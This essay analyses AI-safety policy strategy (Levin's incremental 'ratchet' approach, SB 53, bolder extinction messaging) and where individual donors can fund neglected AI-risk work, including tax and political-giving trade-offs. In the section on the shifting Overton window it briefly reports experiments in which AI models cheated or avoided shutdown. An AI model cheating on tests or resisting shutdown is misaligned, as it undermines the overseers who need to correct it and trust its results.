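Levin's main American example of a ratchet was the requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI that developers of the largest models report information to the Commerce Department. Levin argued that the government would now have an office to collect and interpret this information, officials experienced in that work, and the legal authority to demand the information. Later governments could expand these without having to create them. He thought none of this would have happened if advocates had worked only on ideal policy.

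President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, in *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions*, Levin wrote that political debate had swung dramatically from catastrophic risk towards innovation and national competitiveness. He mentioned "maintaining Commerce's reporting requirements" as a possible suggestion to the new government. Advocates now had to defend requirements that he had expected them to expand. The order was always a weak way to lock in progress, because the next president could cancel it on the first day in office.

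Legislation has held up better. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, soon after the Commission published a code of practice that supplied much of the missing detail. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a separate set of rules, on high-risk uses such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The proposal was a retreat, but it mostly left alone the provisions Levin cared about.

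California's SB 53 is closer to what he had hoped for. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Levin explained it the same day in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. He called it a "pretty great step" and hoped later legislation would build on it. Its full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

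- Publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, crimes by AI acting without real human oversight, or loss of control.
- Publish a report on each new model that summarises its catastrophic risks and any outside testing.
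- Send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Brookings, in *What is California’s AI safety law*, notes that the limit is 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.
- Allow employees to report serious dangers without retaliation.
- Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

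The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for violating the company's own framework. One reader worried that the ban on misleading statements would encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Levin replied that they could not stay silent, because the law also requires them to publish their assessments. The reader pointed out that this requirement does not cover interviews and blog posts, where silence is still the safest choice.

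SB 53 does more for transparency than for security. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Lawfare notes that its transparency duties formalise what a few developers, including Anthropic, already did. The immediate effect on those companies may be small, though they can no longer quietly drop the practice. The law also gave a government office ongoing reports on frontier AI eight months after the federal order was revoked, though Congress could still override it.

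SB 53 is mixed evidence for small steps, however. The Center for AI Safety, in *AISN 63: California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, described it as a weaker sequel to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. California's legislators tried for the stronger bill first and passed the weaker one after that failed, a sequence Levin said effective people in Washington tend to avoid.

### The case for bolder speech

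Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), interprets the failure of SB 1047 differently in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). MIRI argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Soares had told friends who helped draft the bill that they should say plainly that AI threatened human extinction and propose rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill should have been even milder, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about regulation as a burden on a normal industry. Soares thought this was natural, since nobody who expected extinction would respond by asking for annual safety reports, and so a modest request can make the warning look insincere.

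This directly challenges Levin, who wanted to combine frank warnings with modest demands. But Soares later recalled thinking that his version would be less likely to pass and would help by changing the debate, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

Soares's evidence that people will listen comes mainly from the response to a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised it privately. Levin argued in his article on powerful institutions that people's claims that an institution privately agrees with them deserve particular doubt, which is a reason for caution here. Soares's friend on SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but noted that bluntness would not necessarily have worked in 2023 just because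 it worked in 2025.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) describes a campaign he devised for ControlAI, the group whose attack on company policies Levin had criticised. ControlAI's staff email politicians, brief them in person on extinction risk and ask for their support. In little more than a year they briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 publicly signed a campaign statement backing binding regulation. Experts had warned that the subject was too far outside the Overton window. Alfour says persuasion was the easiest part, because most lawmakers had never heard the argument.

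A reader who checked the list found that only 35 of the 112 politicians sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The reader looked up five of those 35 and found just one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour also cited two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, but the reader replied that the Lords debate many subjects and have little power. The signatures show that blunt talk about extinction need not scare politicians away. They don't show that those politicians would vote for a costly law, and Alfour seems to know this. He told another commenter that he wants a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last. His plan is still a ratchet, but extinction is the stated reason from the first step.

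Proposals in Washington have since become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law yet. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is close to the licensing that Levin said in 2024 was outside the Overton window.

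People on both sides of the argument may have helped move the window, and so may events. One of Soares's critics thought it had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that experiments in which models cheated or avoided shutdown had done at least as much, and he credited the people who showed them to members of Congress. *Defeatism as disempowerment* presents government action as often the result of public pressure, and its examples include a Trump executive order on AI oversight that the Council on Foreign Relations assessed in June 2026. None of these accounts has a way to separate the causes, which all grew stronger over the same years.

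The bills themselves offer a narrower test of Levin's theory. He argued in 2024 that by this stage Congress would only need to expand an existing regulator, but each of the three bills would create a new one. All three would put it in the Commerce Department, where the 2023 reporting requirement had been, which is some continuity, although Commerce was an obvious choice anyway. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

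## Gaps that Levin thinks individual donors can fill

Bills like these need supporters in Congress, and Levin thinks election campaigns are one area where private donors can do what a large foundation cannot. Many people who worry about AI risk assume that their small gifts make no difference. If a group needs $1 million and a large funder plans to cover whatever is missing, an individual's $10,000 gift lets the funder give $10,000 less, and the group ends up with the same amount. Donors call this "funging". The funder can spend the $10,000 it saves on its next-best grant, so the gift isn't wasted, but the funder decides where that money goes.

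In *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (2 December 2024), Levin argued that this often doesn't happen. He wrote for people who already wanted to reduce AI risk, and listed four kinds of work where he thought individual donors mattered. He said several senior colleagues at Open Philanthropy had argued with him about this, but he didn't give their reasons.

### Four kinds of gap

Levin thought some work would achieve less if a major funder paid for it, or paid for more than half of it. A think tank that gets most of its budget from Open Philanthropy, for example, may find it awkward to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and may have to close if the funder loses interest. Money from AI companies can also make some work less effective. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has an obvious conflict of interest if it takes money from people who work at the companies it assesses,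 so donations from people without such ties are more valuable to it.

Large funders also miss work that is small or urgent. Levin's examples were events with a fixed date, one-person projects, and people who need support while changing careers. Grantmakers are short of time, as he had said the year before, and may not hear of such a project until it is too late.

The law strictly limits gifts made directly to political candidates, known as "hard money", according to *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, an essay on the industry's political money. A candidate therefore needs many donors, however rich any one of them is. Levin included political action committees and donor networks in this gap. The limits don't apply to super PACs, which can raise and spend as much as they like if they don't coordinate with candidates. The 2024 elections had just ended, so he suggested saving for later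 campaigns.

Finally, large funders have decided to stay out of some areas. When a reader asked which ones, Levin named some forms of policy advocacy and research on moral patienthood (which kinds of beings have interests that count morally). He did not feel able to make a convincing public case for any particular project. He was willing to share his opinions on advocacy and campaigns privately, but only with people who planned to give about $25,000 or more over the next couple of years.

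A project may also lack money because experienced funders looked at it and thought it was bad. Levin discussed this problem, called adverse selection, in a later exchange about a tool for assessing grants. He worried about it most when the gift was large, the project was risky, or the group had been around for a while. Small projects are more likely to have escaped the big funders' notice, and usually do little harm if they fail. He encouraged people giving six figures or more to check with professional grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy's advisers. This is sensible, but it gives Open Philanthropy some influence over gifts that were supposed to be independent of it.

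### Who should choose the recipient

Donors who don't want to choose a project themselves can give to a fund. Levin suggested the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Giving to a fund is quick, leaves the assessment to a professional, and may bring a tax deduction. Direct giving can be even faster for an urgent project, and can support campaigns and lobbying groups that some funds may be unable to support. It also lets recipients who are sensitive about their reputation avoid being linked to a particular fund, and adds another person to the few who assess grants.

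That last advantage depends on the donor being good at it. One donor, in a comment on the EA Forum's *Effective giving* page, described trying to make charities less dependent on a few funders. The donor had a full-time job in an unrelated field, could do research only in the evenings and at weekends, and did not trust the result. The money ended up going to funds, so a few grantmakers were again making the decisions.

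Levin proposed that people who work on AI risk donate within their own field, because they hear about opportunities that funders miss and can judge them better than most donors. He knew that many of them preferred to support global health or animal welfare to hedge against being wrong about AI, to show that their altruism was sincere, or to keep up their morale. He suggested that they work out how large a gift would satisfy those aims and give the rest of their donations to AI work. He also thought hedging made more sense for a foundation or a movement than for one person, who would be unlikely to split the week between two part-time jobs in different causes.

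The comparison with jobs is weak. Someone with two part-time jobs learns less about each field, but someone who gives to a malaria charity on GiveWell's advice loses very little expertise in AI. Levin's point about information is stronger, although the people who know most about a project are often friends with whoever runs it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post that there are definitely good projects which major donors find hard to fund, but warned that there are terrible ones too. He was also nervous about what happens to a community when people give money to those they work and socialise with. Levin accepted that donors should apply a "pretty strong penalty" to such gifts, but thought they could still use their expertise to assess people they did not know, such as a policy group thousands of miles away whose approach they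 found promising. Funding strangers reduces the conflict of interest but loses some of the advantage of hearing about projects through friends and colleagues.

Levin gave nothing in 2024. He kept coming across very good projects that Open Philanthropy and others could not fund quickly enough, or at all, and thought he had a good chance of making a valuable five-figure gift within a few years. If he had given, he would probably have chosen campaigns or political action committees.

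Writing as tlevin, he later settled on a compromise of giving away 5% of his income each year and saving another 5% for a larger gift. Waiting lets a donor learn more, and he thought one gift of $150,000 was probably better than ten of $15,000 because a group can hire someone with the larger sum. But an early gift may help a field grow, and a donor who waits may become less generous or lose the money. He has also written that the case for waiting is much weaker if the key decisions about AI will come in the next few years, which would favor giving more now than his even split does.

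### The tax argument

Around the start of December 2025, Levin made another argument for political giving in *tlevin's quick takes*. He thought many donors, especially those giving more than $100,000 a year, were too quick to assume they should stick to tax-deductible gifts.

His example is a single person in San Francisco who earns $500,000, has a marginal tax rate of 42.53%, and can afford to give up $10,000 of after-tax income. A lobbying group would get $10,000, while a charity could get about $17,400 because the deduction returns $7,400 to the donor. If the donor's employer matches the gift, the charity gets $34,800, or 3.48 times what the donor gave up.

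A reader pointed out that Google matches only $10,000 per person each year. The table adds that case to Levin's figures. Its last column shows how much more good a dollar must do at the 501(c)(4) for a donation there to be equally effective.

| Donor's position | 501(c)(3) gets | 501(c)(4) gets | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit from deduction | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.00 |
| Deduction, no match | $17,400 | $10,000 | 1.74 |
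| Deduction, match capped at $10,000 | $27,400 | $10,000 | 2.74 |
| Deduction, full match | $34,800 | $10,000 | 3.48 |

Levin said donors should also compare their tax advantage with other donors', although most people would choose the charity based on the middle of this table. Many gifts in this field come from people with high tax rates and employer matches. If everyone who can claim a deduction does so, 501(c)(4) groups and campaigns will struggle to raise money, and they will often include the best remaining opportunities. He guessed that a donor needed a multiplier of at least 3.5 to have a comparative advantage in deductible giving.

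Suppose two donors have $10,000 each, and only one has a full match. If the matched donor gives to the charity and the other gives to the lobbying group, the charity gets $34,800 and the lobbying group gets $10,000. If they swap, the charity gets only $17,400 and the lobbying group still gets $10,000. So if someone should fund the lobbying, Levin is right that it should be the donor without a match.

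Levin's argument does not establish that someone should give to the lobbying group. The unmatched donor, acting alone, still has to believe that a dollar does 1.74 times as much good there. The two donors cannot agree to divide the work, because trading political gifts in this way is illegal. His argument also depends on non-deductible work being short of money, which he believes based on a guess about how other donors behave.

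Others have estimated the difference. *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think* multiplies the value of a gift to a 501(c)(4) by 0.75 for the lost deduction and by 1.5 for the group's ability to lobby, which puts the 501(c)(4) about 12% ahead. For Levin's San Franciscan, the first figure would be about 0.57, which would put the 501(c)(4) about 14% behind. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political action committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. If he is right, the tax hardly matters, but his figure is also a guess.

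Two details of the tax rules help Levin's case. *End of year donation taxes 101* explains that people gain from deducting a gift only if their total deductions exceed the standard deduction, which was then $15,750 for a single person. Many people on ordinary incomes are therefore in the first row of the table and lose nothing by giving to a lobbying group. Since 2026, federal law has also excluded gifts up to 0.5% of income from the deduction. Levin's donor therefore can't deduct the first $2,500, which reduces the $17,400 to about $15,900 if the federal tax rate is 35%.

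Political gifts have another drawback, which Levin has discussed elsewhere. They are public, so a gift to one party can later hurt the donor's chances of getting a job in an administration run by the other. He warned that even small gifts from several elections ago can cause trouble, but made exceptions for people who had already given to that party, had publicly criticised the other party, or could not see themselves working for it. People with careers in policy, whom he thinks best able to judge political opportunities in AI, therefore often have the most to lose by giving to campaigns.

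### Epoch, Tarbell and PauseAI US

Levin named two groups that anyone could support. For a quick, tax-deductible donation, he recommended Epoch, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress and studies where it is heading. Its founder, Jaime Sevilla, had said that extra small gifts would pay for more short reports. In the comments, Levin added Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

Epoch AI and Tarbell are not good examples of the gaps Levin describes. Open Philanthropy had already given Epoch about $13 million, and gave another $8.5 million four months later, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Tarbell received more than $1 million from the same funder in 2025. Small gifts could make both groups slightly more independent, but gifts to well-known, well-supported organisations like these are the most likely to replace money that a larger funder would otherwise have given.

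PauseAI US fitted his description better. Holly Elmore, who leads it, replied within hours that individual donors could make a big difference to her group, and asked readers to vote for it in the forum's donation election. Levin had been unsure about PauseAI a year earlier. Donors trying to fill his fourth gap have to decide whether a large funder stayed away for reasons of its own or because it doubted the work would help, and Levin's post gave readers no way to tell for a group like PauseAI US.

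Epoch became controversial in April 2025, when three of its staff left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *casebash's shortform*, Chris Leong accused them of damaging trust. He argued that people worried about AI risk had shared information freely with forecasters, some of whom were now using it to speed up AI. He thought Epoch's research was very good, but that the case for funding it was now significantly weaker. One reader replied that an organisation that hires only people who fear AI will produce forecasts that confirm the fear. Leong said he had not proposed such a hiring policy, and later called for a second forecasting group. An Epoch employee welcomed the idea and listed seven groups that already did similar work.

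Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but said he had become more sceptical of AI risk and, on balance, supported faster AI development. Another commenter wondered whether Epoch should offer refunds to people who had donated when its views were different. Levin did not defend the departures, but he downvoted a comment suggesting that the AI safety community had trusted Epoch too readily, because the commenter had posted screenshots of Epoch's statements without explaining what contradicted them. The commenter declined to continue the discussion.

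Levin had recommended Epoch for improving the evidence about where AI is going, and the departures did not change that. But Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and accepts that some of its research may speed up that progress. A donor who wants to reduce risk has to believe that better public information will reduce it even when AI companies also use the information.

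### What Good Ventures would not fund

Large funders avoid some areas, including the right-of-centre advocacy that Good Ventures left to other donors. Around the time of Levin's post, Muehlhauser said that the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, and denied that Good Ventures avoided everything even slightly right of centre. It still funded plenty of work with Republicans, including work by Horizon fellows. He thought other donors had millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, available for projects Good Ventures would not support.

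A commenter, Jason, did not blame Good Ventures for declining work that conflicted with its values. But he argued that a funder on which a whole field depends should be open about its limits so that others can adjust, for example by earning money to donate to a neglected area instead of looking for a job in it. This is also a practical objection to Levin's advice, since donors cannot fill a gap that funders have not described.

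Another critic thought Muehlhauser was playing down the problem. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and said that other donors rejected most of the grants it suggested to them. People thinking of starting a right-of-centre group would therefore expect trouble raising money. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, and the critic accepted that the share might be much lower in AI governance. In 2025 other donors supplied about a fifth of the money the funder directed across all its causes, so the estimate is now too high, but most of the money still depends on Good Ventures' preferences.

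The critic also suspected that staff would underrate projects Good Ventures disliked, because repeated disagreement would strain the relationship. Outsiders have no good way to check this. If it is true, the funder's advice to other donors would be least reliable on the projects that need those donors.

### How the gaps had changed by late 2026

Epoch no longer needs small gifts to pay for reports. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million, more than it had given in all previous years combined. The grant also made Epoch more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which provided about 98% of the money from the gifts of $70,000 or more that Epoch lists for 2026, up from about 86% in 2025.

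Career changes, one of Levin's examples of small and urgent projects, are less neglected than he implied, because Coefficient Giving sends people who want to change careers to a separate funding programme. But its open request for governance proposals, a last resort for projects under $200,000 a year, closed in January 2026, so those projects now have one fewer funder to try.

Politics has changed most. In February 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* reported the company's gift to Public First and that Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC, planned to spend $125 million. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had more than $50 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. One of the three super PACs linked to it backs Republicans, so some money now reaches the right-of-centre work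 that Good Ventures avoids. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on elections by late June and their opponents $22 million, though neither side had achieved much. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Anthropic's gift to Public First Action did not fill the electoral gap directly, because the company had barred its use to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only when Transformer asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors. The restriction may have little effect, because if Public First Action uses Anthropic's money for public education, it can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Outsiders cannot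 easily tell whether this happens, because the group does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this lack of disclosure.

Other safety groups still spent little on lobbying. One forum writer calculated in 2026 that the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, compared with more than $100 million by the AI industry. The writer urged donors to give up their tax deductions, much as Levin had. A reader replied that charities such as PauseAI US, which can offer deductions, were also short of money because most large funders disliked their kind of advocacy. That counts against Levin's tax argument, under which the shortage should fall mainly on groups whose donors get no deduction. Smaller donors also could not fund ControlAI, which lobbies but was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or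 more.

Small donors still have an advantage in hard money because contribution limits stop large funders from taking over. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 hard money donations worth more than $880,000, an average of just under $3,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. These are the informed donors Levin had in mind, but a candidate who takes their money also has to explain why so much of it comes from AI company employees.
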